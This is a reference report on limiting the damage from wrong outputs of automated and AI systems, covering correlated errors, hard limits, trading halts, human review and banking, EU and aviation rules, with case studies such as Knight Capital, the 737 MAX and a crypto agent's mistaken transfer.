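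In a working paper for the European Central Bank, Kazinnik (2026) studied whether AI investors would withdraw from a mutual fund. Each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose 100 people have $1 each in a fund that holds $20 in cash and $80 in bonds, and the bonds fetch only 80 cents in the dollar in a hurried sale. If 20 people withdraw, nobody loses. If 50 withdraw, the fund must sell $37.50 of bonds to raise the missing $30, and the 50 who stay share the remaining $42.50, or 85 cents each, so an investor who expects others to withdraw does better to withdraw first.

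Investors trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, coordinated well but withdrew too much when the fund's assets might default. Investors run by language models understood the game but held different beliefs about it, which weakened their coordination. Kazinnik concludes that an AI's design is itself a source of instability. The result also complicates the usual case for diversity, because investors in this game lose nothing if they all agree to stay.

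All of these are small artificial markets, and most of the language models in them are now old. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), run with the Bank of England and Germany's central bank, will compare language-model fund managers with rule-based ones and look for the conditions that make their decisions more alike. It was under way in June 2026, with no published results.

### Do models stay different in a crisis?

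In the Alpha Arena contests, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen 1,418 under identical instructions. That difference doesn't rule out a monoculture, because two models can trade at different rates and still sell the same share during the same market fall. Models that trade differently can also make similar errors, as the forecasting study with an average error correlation of 0.77 suggests.

Agents' behaviour on ordinary days reveals little about how they will behave on bad ones. Suppose that on 99 days out of 100, each of many agents independently has a 4% chance of selling a share, and on the remaining day something alarming happens and each has a 90% chance. Over the long run, any two agents' decisions to sell have a correlation of 0.16, but on ordinary days the correlation is zero. Someone who watches the agents for 60 trading days has a 55% chance of seeing no alarming day, in which case they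 would conclude that the agents act independently.

The funds of 2007 belonged to separate firms and used secret models, but under pressure they all faced lenders' demands for collateral and rules to cut positions after losses. These constraints lie outside the model, so buying a different model doesn't remove them. Diversity probably does help when agents trade without borrowed money and the danger is that they will misread news in the same way. Differences between heavily leveraged traders in calm markets are weak evidence of safety.

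### Errors that science inherits

In science, an error usually spreads when researchers reuse flawed work. In one case that did not involve AI, the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky wrote a paper in 1992 and 1993 that other researchers studied in seminars and used in their own work years before it was formally published. He discovered only around 1999, when a colleague checked every step of his lectures, that a key lemma (a result used in proving others) was false. He proved a weaker lemma that was enough for all the known applications and published the corrected argument in 2006.

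Voevodsky's case suggests how to trace a false result through the literature. For each paper that cites the result, someone has to check whether the argument needs the false part, whether a weaker version would be enough, and which later papers are affected. Suppose ten papers use a lemma and ten more use each of those, for a total of 110. If only 30% at each step depend on the false part, 3 papers are affected at the first step and 9 at the second. Counting citations would then give about nine times the true total of 12.

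Errors in a dataset can spread directly to many AI systems. Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller estimated in 2021 that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Developers who use such a set to pick the model with the best score may all be selecting partly for agreement with the same mistakes.

The best-documented case of a shared software default is in brain imaging. A functional MRI scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes and measures activity in each. With so many cubes, some will appear active by chance, so researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring active cubes. Their software calculates how large a cluster must be to make chance an unlikely explanation.

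In *Cluster failure* (2016), Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson tested three common software packages for analysing brain scans. They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest, divided them into random groups and ran about three million analyses as if the people had been doing a task. Nobody had been doing one, so any activation the packages reported was false. False activations should have appeared in 5% of analyses, but the rate reached 70% in the worst cases.

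One reason was that the packages, all conventional software, were built on the assumption that the similarity in noise between neighbouring cubes fades quickly with distance, along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it fades more slowly, so large clusters arise by chance more often than the packages allowed for. One package also contained a bug that went unnoticed for 15 years, although its developers later argued that the bug alone had made only a modest difference.

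The original paper said that its results called about 40,000 studies into question, and newspapers repeated the number. The authors soon changed this to "a number of" studies and limited the concern to weakly significant results. Nichols estimated that about 15,000 papers had used the cluster method, about 3,500 of them with the lenient setting that had the worst error rates. Even those were not necessarily wrong, because a strong effect would survive a stricter test.

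A shared default also weakens replication, the usual protection against chance findings. Suppose two laboratories look for an effect that doesn't exist. With a 5% false positive rate, both will report some activation in 0.25% of such cases. At 40%, both will do so in 16%, 64 times as often. Readers should have doubts if the two clusters are in different places, but Eklund and colleagues found that false clusters were more common in some parts of the brain than in others, so the locations may also match.

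### Testing for shared errors

An organisation can begin by adding columns to its inventory of automated decisions for the underlying model and its version, the data feed, the code libraries and the cloud provider. Counting vendors isn't enough, because a bank might buy ten tools from seven companies and find that six of the tools run on the same language model. Balancer's losses spread to other projects that had copied its code, and a list of suppliers wouldn't have shown that connection either.

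An organisation can apply the FSB's three concerns to each common component by asking how critical the decisions that depend on it are, how many of them there are, and how quickly it could replace the component. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that, after failures at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services in 2026, the Bank urged firms not to rely on a single provider of critical software. Adding a second supplier reduces this risk only if that supplier doesn't rent from the first.

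The next step is to test the systems together. The organisation can give them all the same false price or faulty model update and record which ones act and in what direction. It then has to feed the effects of those actions back into the test. In the ten-fund example, testing each fund alone against a 5% fall would show one fund selling and nine doing nothing. The Bank of England has run exercises in several rounds, in which firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn what the others did and respond again. Tests with agents can run many more rounds, and testers can also vary the wording of the instructions.

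Finally, the organisation should collect cases with known answers and measure how often its systems are wrong together. If the measured correlation between two systems' errors is 0.3, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.60 with 30 cases, and from 0.24 to 0.36 with 1,000. Thirty cases are therefore too few to tell whether the errors are uncorrelated or strongly correlated.

Calm and stressed cases need separate measurements, and there will rarely be 1,000 stressed cases. Until there are, it's safer to set limits on the assumption that systems with a common component will all fail on the same day.

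## Limiting what a wrong output can do

Some wrong outputs will get past every check. Suppose a firm makes a million automated decisions a year and 1% of them are wrong. If two independent checks each catch 90% of the errors, 100 wrong decisions still take effect, and more do if both checks miss the same kind of error. The harm from those decisions depends on what the firm lets the system do, how fast it acts and how soon it stops. A designer can set limits on all three without knowing where the next error will be.

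The simplest protection is to let a model recommend actions but not take them. This takes staff time, slows decisions, and fails when people approve recommendations without checking them. The alternative is to let the system act but limit the damage it can do.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the conventional order-routing program at the trading firm Knight Capital began buying and selling huge quantities of shares that nobody had ordered.

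The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and counted the shares traded so that it would stop when the order was complete. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code, which reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server, Power Peg started up without its counter and kept trading.

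It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had also sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. (The firm's first estimate was $440 million.)

Knight had a warning before the market opened. From 8:01 that morning, 89 minutes before the opening, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". The firm had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

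A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would still have left a loss of about $51 million. The actual loss by then may have been lower, because the failed repair probably made losses grow faster later.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner. The unwanted trades built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit to the program that sent orders. Its positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so they would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which would have been roughly $140,000 on a $2 million position.

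### Hard limits and trading halts

A hard limit is a bound on actions, enforced outside the model, that the model can't change. The American market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to have such limits. Their controls must block duplicate orders, orders with an obviously wrong price or size, and orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker has to review the controls regularly, and its chief executive has to certify each year that they comply. Knight's chief executive had instead certified that the firm had "processes" for complying, a drafting error he hadn't noticed. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

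Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these didn't count orders that hadn't yet gone through. Suppose a trader with a $10 million limit holds $9 million of shares and sends ten orders of $1 million at once. If the program checks each order only against her current holdings, all ten pass and she ends up with $19 million. To prevent this, the limit has to count pending orders as well.

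Citigroup's controls only partly contained an error in May 2022, when a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. The controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an execution program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. He had been able to dismiss a pop-up that listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines. Britain's regulators criticised the bank for lacking a hard block that would have rejected the entire order.

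Hard limits also stop some correct actions. If a fund has a good reason to trade ten times its usual amount, someone must be able to raise the limit. Managers under pressure may raise it too readily, as managers at JPMorgan did in 2012.

Exchanges also halt trading when prices move too far. For most large American companies, trading pauses for five minutes if the price stays for 15 seconds at a limit 5% away from its recent average. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020. These halts, which regulators tightened after the flash crash of 2010, give people time to find errors and buyers time to return. They protect the market more than the firm with the fault. The SEC identified 75 stocks in which Knight did more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%. Even with halts at 5%, Knight could have kept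 trading in many of the other 79 affected stocks.

A badly chosen trading halt can make a fall in prices worse, because investors who expect it rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if share prices fell 7%. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule.

### A faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

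A limit on each action gives little protection if the program can repeat the action. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS followed a fixed rule, not a learned model. A sensor on each side of the nose measured the angle, but MCAS was "designed to rely on a single" sensor, according to the Indonesian accident report quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019).

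*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the American accident investigator NTSB, draws on preliminary findings about two crashes. On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, and the crew corrected it with a switch. But MCAS could act again five seconds after each correction if the sensor still showed a steep angle, and it did so more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few movements, and all 189 people on board died.

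On 10 March 2019 the two angle-of-attack sensors on an Ethiopian Airlines flight differed by 59 degrees. The crew appear to have switched off the motor that moved the tail, but the tail was already in a position that forced the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before the crash, the motor seems to have been on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died in the crash.

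Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted tail movement, although the flight manuals didn't mention MCAS. It tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but didn't simulate the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. On the real flights, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake, as a stall warning, and set off alerts about speed and altitude. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that official guidance allowed Boeing to assume a response within three seconds, and that the Lion Air pilots took longer.

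Because of these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic", which meant less demanding safety requirements. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, switched off the motor and completed the flight. But pilot intervention worked on only one of three flights, and a safeguard that unreliable needed much better testing than it got.

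Boeing's redesigned software compares the readings from the two sensors and does not act if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more, so it would not have acted on either fatal flight. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the controls.

The value of a second sensor depends on why sensors fail. Suppose each gives a false high reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on one sensor will act wrongly that often. If the software acts only when two sensors agree, and their failures are independent, both will be wrong on one flight in 10 billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects both, such as ice, both will be wrong on about one flight in 10 million, a thousand times as often. A drawback of the second sensor is that the software switches itself off when the two disagree, so pilots have to fly without it on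 about two flights in 100,000.

Even a third sensor doesn't remove the danger of shared errors. In 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions. The flight computers rejected the third sensor's correct reading and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the pilots regained control.

### The agent that gave away its tokens

On 22 February 2026, a language-model agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send about $300 in cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked it for money. Instead, it sent everything it held of one token. In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's builder, Nik Pash (who writes as pashpashpash), explains that the agent had crashed earlier that day because a tool's name was too long. He started a new session, and the agent reread its old conversations to find out what it had been doing, but it did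 not learn from them that it already owned 52 million tokens, a gift from the currency's creator.

The agent then bought about $300 worth of the token and checked its balance only afterwards. It treated all 52 million tokens as the new purchase and sent them. The correct amount was the difference between the balances before and after the purchase, but the agent had never looked up the earlier balance.

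Estimates of the loss differ. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) repeats the agent's figure of about $250,000, while Pash says roughly $450,000. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts the tokens' market value at $441,000 but reports that the recipient got only around $40,000 for them. The market price of a little-traded token is a poor guide to what 52 million of them would fetch at once. Pash is the only source for the explanation of the error, and the publicity brought the agent more fees, so some caution is reasonable.

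Here the AI both made the mistake and carried out the action. Pash had told the agent to make no mistakes, but that instruction put no hard limit on what it could do. He had given it $50,000, but the possible loss grew when strangers added tokens worth several times as much. A wallet that refused any transfer above $500 would have blocked the payment. It would also need a daily limit, because an agent with the same false belief could otherwise send $450,000 in 900 transfers of $500.

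Companies now sell similar access to ordinary investors. Finder reviewed five platforms and found that all leave the risk of an agent's investment decisions with the customer. Robinhood limits the loss by keeping the agent's money in a separate account. It also notifies the customer of each trade, but the notification may come too late to prevent a loss.

### Control over the model's parameters

Limits are useless if the wrong person, or an agent, can change them. The same applies to a model's parameters, the numbers inside its formulas. In the lending formula used earlier, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(5 − 4*d*)), an applicant with a *d* of 0.70 has a 10% chance of default. Changing the 5 to a 6 reduces this to 3.9%, which puts her under the bank's 5% limit without any change to the code.

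Staff at the investment firm Two Sigma could change its models' parameters in a database after the firm had approved the models. One employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which altered the firm's investment decisions. In January 2025 the SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in some of the firm's investment models by March 2019, but that the firm did not address them until August 2023. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

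Prosecutors later charged a former employee named Wu with fraud and money laundering. According to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025), the indictment alleges that once the firm discovered his changes, he changed further parameters to hide them. A person, not an AI, changed the models, but an AI agent that can write to the same database could do similar damage by accident.

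A firm can require a second person to approve each change, and have a separate program compare the live parameters with the approved copy before every run. These checks slow down urgent corrections, and they fail if the two people collude or if a system administrator can edit both copies.

### Staged release, monitoring and reversal

In a staged release, a new system handles a small share of the work first. If a fault would lose a firm $10 million a minute with the new system handling every order, the firm loses about $100,000 a minute when the system handles 1% of them. Staging also delays the full release, so if the new system is better, the old one keeps making most of the decisions in the meantime.

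Knight installed its new code in stages, on a few servers at a time over several days. But the trading program the code was for did not start until 1 August, so the earlier stages couldn't show how the servers would handle the new orders. Each stage has to include real work, and enough of it to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one decision in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 decisions will miss it about 90% of the time. A trial needs about 30,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once. Even a long trial can miss a fault that appears only at full scale, such as when orders are large enough to move the price.

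Monitoring needs a threshold at which the system stops. Suppose a program checks a firm's losses every minute of the trading day and stops trading if they are unusually large. If normal results follow a bell curve, a threshold of three standard deviations will cause about 130 false stops a year. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces this to about three, but the firm will lose more before a real fault triggers the stop. Comparing the orders a system sends out with the orders it received can give a clearer signal. The SEC noted that Knight had no such control on its router.

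Operators should usually stop a faulty trading system before diagnosing it. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect from the market, so staff looked for the cause while the program kept trading. Stopping liquidations on a lending platform can be unsafe, though, and an aircraft needs some way to keep flying. The designer therefore has to choose a safe state and test that the system can reach it.

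The last protection is to undo the effects of a wrong output, but often this is only partly possible. After Knight's error, the exchanges cancelled trades only in the six stocks whose prices had moved most. Returning to an earlier version of a program can also fail, as it did at Knight, where the earlier version contained the fault. Engineers should test switching back to an earlier version before they need to do it.

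### When human review helps

Human review has a mixed record. The radiologists described earlier became less accurate when an AI suggested a wrong classification. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan advice from a language model on six cases. One group received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases and scored about 73%, while the group given correct advice scored 85%.

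In the most cited overview, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people working with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. Compared with the better of the two, the pairs lost most on decisions and tended to gain when the people were more accurate than the AI. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current models.

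Newer evidence shows that the design of the review matters. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI sorted mammograms by risk, sent most of them to one radiologist instead of two, and marked suspicious areas, so radiologists could spend more effort on the difficult images. They did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers than with standard reading. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers discovered between screenings were no more common. But people who use AI may also lose skill. In a 2025 observational study in Poland, doctors who had become used to AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations without it, down from 28% before they began using it.

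People also make mistakes that automation avoids. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared expert judgement with formulas or statistical rules. The formulas and rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts clearly did better in only a few studies. More recently, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang examined American bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, so some reviewers add information that a model lacks.

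For yes-or-no decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a model makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer corrects 12 of them but also overturns 2% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds about 20 new errors. The total rises to 28. If she overturned only 0.5% of the correct decisions, the total would fall to 13.

Whether to keep the reviewer depends on how much harm each error does, as well as on the number of errors. Wrongly delaying 20 payments may be acceptable if the reviewer also stops one that would ruin the firm. It therefore makes sense to reserve human review for large or irreversible actions and cases unlike the training data, and to test reviewers with planted errors. People are most likely to add mistakes or stop paying attention when they review thousands of small, similar decisions.

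### How much authority to grant

The table combines these considerations into a starting point. Exposure is the largest loss a fault can cause before it stops. It equals the hard limit or the rate of loss multiplied by the time to stop, whichever is smaller. If there is no reliable limit or stop, the designer should treat exposure as large.

| Can anyone undo the action? | Speed | Exposure | Authority to grant | Example |
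|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, easily | Any | Small | Act alone, with monitoring | Cooling settings within a safe range |
| Yes, with effort | Slow enough for people to stop | Moderate | Act within limits; people check a random sample, including refusals | Small personal loans |
| No | Too fast for people to stop | Small, because of a limit on the total | Act within hard limits, with an automatic stop | Splitting a share purchase into small orders |
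| No | Too fast for people to stop | Large | None until the designer adds a limit or a delay | An agent that can empty its wallet |
| No | Slow enough for a full check | Large | Propose only; someone with independent information decides | Foreclosing on a house |
| No | Too fast for a full check, and stopping is also dangerous | Large | Act only with independent inputs, a limit on repeated actions and an override tested under realistic conditions | Flight controls |

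## What rules require before a model is relied on

So far, this reference has mostly described checks and limits that an organisation can choose to adopt. Whether it has to adopt them depends on its industry, its country and sometimes the type of software.

### SR 26-2 and American banks

From 2011, American bank supervisors used guidance known as SR 11-7 on how banks should test and manage their models. On 17 April 2026, the three federal agencies that supervise banks replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The other two agencies are the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC).

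The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The law firm Orrick explains in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the old definition also covered methods based on mathematical theories and didn't require a model to be complex. The lending formula used earlier is statistical, but a bank could argue that it is too simple to count as a model.

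Under SR 26-2, checking a model has three parts. Reviewers assess its conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and data. For the three-year loan, they should object to a probability that covers only twelve months. Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. If the model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 5% chance of default, about 50 should default. If 80 do, and defaults are independent, the excess is more than four standard deviations, so the bank should look for a fault. Ongoing monitoring looks for signs that the model is getting worse as customers, products and markets change.

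The agencies also describe "effective challenge", which means criticism by subject experts who are independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get the model changed. The London Whale model lacked this because the employee who ran it reported to the person who had created it. Banks should also consider the aggregate risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods.

How thorough the review should be depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. In an urgent case, a bank may use a model before finishing the review if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use. Bought models need review too. If the supplier withholds the code, the bank can still compare the model's scores with later defaults.

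### What the guidance leaves out

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, but it may also be relevant to smaller banks that have many complex models or unusual activities. Orrick puts the old threshold at $1 billion.

SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

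It does not cover generative or agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave banks to choose suitable controls for these systems under their own risk management. Other learned models, such as a credit score built from decision trees, are still covered.

The definition also excludes simple arithmetic, such as sums in a spreadsheet, and deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A statistical model that runs on spreadsheets, as the London Whale model did, would still count. However, Orrick notes that the agencies dropped detailed passages on checking computer code and back-testing value at risk, two checks that could have exposed the London Whale model's error. Simple spreadsheets may instead be covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires companies listed in America to assess their controls over financial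 reporting every year, including controls on any spreadsheet that could cause a serious error in their accounts.

### Flexibility or a gap?

Supporters of the change value its flexibility, since the same model can be harmless at one bank and dangerous at another. Orrick reports complaints that supervisors had applied the old guidance too rigidly, especially to small banks. The American Bankers Association welcomed the new version, saying it makes room for responsible innovation. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for lighter requirements for smaller institutions (Randall, 2026, *Fed's Bowman pushes for lighter-touch AI oversight at smaller firms*).

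Critics accept that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for language models, but object that the agencies removed it without a replacement. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that the old guidance gave each model a named owner and an independent reviewer. When several AI agents pass results to one another, a mistake can spread through all of them, and it may be unclear who is responsible. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, said in November that AI developers struggle to make their models "numerically and legally precise" (CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*).

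The exclusion matters more if banks are adopting these systems quickly. Generative AI already made up 56% of the AI systems in the British survey described earlier, although American banks may differ. Lending and consumer laws narrow the gap, because they apply whatever software a bank uses. For example, a lender that refuses an applicant must give reasons even if an agent made the decision. But the case for flexibility mainly supports lighter checks on minor models, not leaving consequential agents without an agreed standard of evidence.

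### What American regulators have done since

In April the agencies planned to ask "in the near future" for public comment on banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The request was still a plan in June (CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*). A mid-November account by the law firm Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), covers developments since April and does not mention such a request. The FDIC has asked for comments that touch on agentic AI, but as part of a review of its IT examinations (FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*).

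Without waiting for the comments, examiners were asking banks by June where they used AI in lending and whether they could switch it off. By October they were also asking what limits banks placed on agents and whether staff could trace an agent's decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, received their own set of questions and risk tiers in September (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*).

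The main addition came on 4 November, when the OCC (2026) published a framework for examining generative and agentic AI. (It uses the term "super intelligence", which the American government has adopted for AI in general.) Examiners can sort each use into one of four tiers. The tier depends on the consequences of a decision, whether it can be reversed, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy and origin, the sensitivity of the data, and how well the bank can explain the output. Real-time credit decisions are an example of the highest tier, and AI-assisted underwriting is in the tier below (Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026)).

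The OCC points out that a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Judging a system by what it can do is a better guide to potential damage than SR 26-2's definition, which leaves out many rule-based programs however much money they control. Speed is not one of the seven factors, but examiners may consider whether a reviewer has enough time to intervene. They may also look for rate limits, kill switches and tested fallback processes, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. The article advises banks to keep records that let them reconstruct an agent's inputs, tool calls and approvals. Steptoe adds that a single test before use may not be enough for a system whose answers vary or whose supplier keeps updating it.

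None of this binds banks. The OCC wrote the framework for its own examiners and doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

### Britain's SS1/23 and the EU AI Act

Britain's equivalent is SS1/23, which the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published in May 2023. It took effect a year later for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. Its five principles cover how banks identify and classify models, govern them, develop and use them, validate them independently, and limit the risk that remains.

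SS1/23 covers more types of calculation than SR 26-2. Its definition includes mathematical methods and models whose output is not a number. Banks should also consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that matter to business decisions. SS1/23 has no general exclusion for generative AI, so a language model that helps to estimate credit risk can fall within it. A senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework. SS1/23 sets out the regulator's expectations and is not itself a law. However, British supervisors don't promise not to criticise banks that ignore it, whereas the American agencies make that promise about their own guidance.

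The EU AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its main duties on high-risk systems. It treats AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not AI that detects financial fraud or scores companies. It also covers safety components, which are broadly parts whose failure could endanger people. The Act does not count a program as AI if it only carries out rules that people wrote, so it would not have covered CBA's overdraft calculator or Robodebt.

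A company that supplies a high-risk system must manage its risks, check that the training data are suitable, keep technical records, make the system log its operation and state how accurate it is. The Act sets no minimum accuracy. The supplier must also design the system so that people can oversee it, with automation bias in mind. For credit scoring, the supplier can carry out the required assessment itself. A bank that uses the system must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it.

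The Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, delayed these duties. They will apply to credit scoring and to safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For safety components in regulated products, such as lifts, they will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. In the meantime, lenders in the EU still have to comply with data protection law, including the CJEU's ruling on SCHUFA's scores.

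### Aviation

The AI Act leaves aircraft mostly to aviation law, which already has demanding rules for software. Developers of conventional flight software must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, with stricter checks where a failure would be more dangerous. A neural network's behaviour depends on thousands of numbers that nobody wrote individually, so a requirement such as "do not advise an unnecessary turn" cannot be traced to a line of code.

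Ordinary testing can't replace that tracing for the most dangerous functions. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would require 1,000 aircraft to fly continuously for about 340 years without such a failure.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed a different kind of evidence in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, published in November 2025. The proposal covers learned systems that assist people or work alongside them, and builds on guidance EASA issued in 2024. Under that guidance, a developer first defines the conditions in which the component will operate and shows that the data represent them. The developer tests the trained model on separate data, then tests it again after converting it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The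 second test matters because rounding can undermine a result proved for exact numbers, as Jia and Rinard showed.

The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has been less specific. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning during use. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and developing methods from experience, but sets no tests that a component must pass.

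Both documents concern AI that becomes part of aviation products or operations. A surrogate model that an engineer uses to design a bracket comes under older rules, which are stricter in one respect. American and European rules allow a manufacturer to rely on analysis to show that a large aircraft's structure is strong enough only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for similar structures. Otherwise the manufacturer has to do physical tests. A new surrogate has no such record, so its prediction alone would not be enough.

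### Journals and research funders

Scientific publishers' rules on AI mostly require disclosure. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to report how they used AI, forbids naming an AI as an author and holds the human authors responsible for the content. Disclosure helps a reviewer decide what to check, but it isn't evidence that a result is right.

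Some journals ask for more. Nature's publisher requires authors to make new code available to reviewers if it is central to the paper's conclusions. The American Economic Association has staff who check whether the authors' data and code reproduce the published numbers. This check would catch a figure that a language model had invented, but it would miss a misleading score caused by leakage, because the code reproduces that score every time. For medical prediction models, many journals recommend a checklist called TRIPOD+AI, which researchers use to report how they divided their data and handled missing values.

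Mathematics journals generally rely on expert reviewers and do not require a computer-checked proof. If they did require one, they would still need reviewers, because the Leiden Declaration's warning about translation would still apply. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts itself, so it did not have to satisfy any journal first.

Research funders' AI rules mainly concern funding applications. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has refused to treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas. It forbids its reviewers to use generative AI when assessing applications. It also requires plans for managing and sharing data, which can help others check a result later. However, it has no general rule that someone must verify an AI's calculation before publication.

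### Four errors under the rules

The table applies these rules to four cases. An agent that sends orders to an American stock exchange would also be subject to the market access rule, which requires hard limits regardless of which software produced the orders.

| Case | Which rule applies | What evidence it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Unit error: a risk model mixes decimals and percentages | SR 26-2 at a large American bank, though it isn't enforceable; securities law at an investment firm such as AXA Rosenberg | SR 26-2 recommends testing before use and comparison with outcomes, but no specific check of units |
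| Spreadsheet error: a formula adds the wrong cells | Not SR 26-2 if the calculation is simple arithmetic; Sarbanes-Oxley if it could seriously affect a listed company's accounts | Under Sarbanes-Oxley, evidence that controls over financial reporting work |
| Language-model agent: it calculates a person's default risk and refuses a loan | Not SR 26-2; OCC examiners may use their November framework; in the EU, the AI Act from 2 December 2027 | No fixed evidence in America, though examiners may ask for test results, limits and records; in the EU, technical records, logs, stated accuracy and human oversight |
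| Surrogate model: it predicts that an aircraft bracket is strong enough | Existing rules on aircraft structures, not EASA's AI proposal | A record of reliable results on similar structures, or physical tests |
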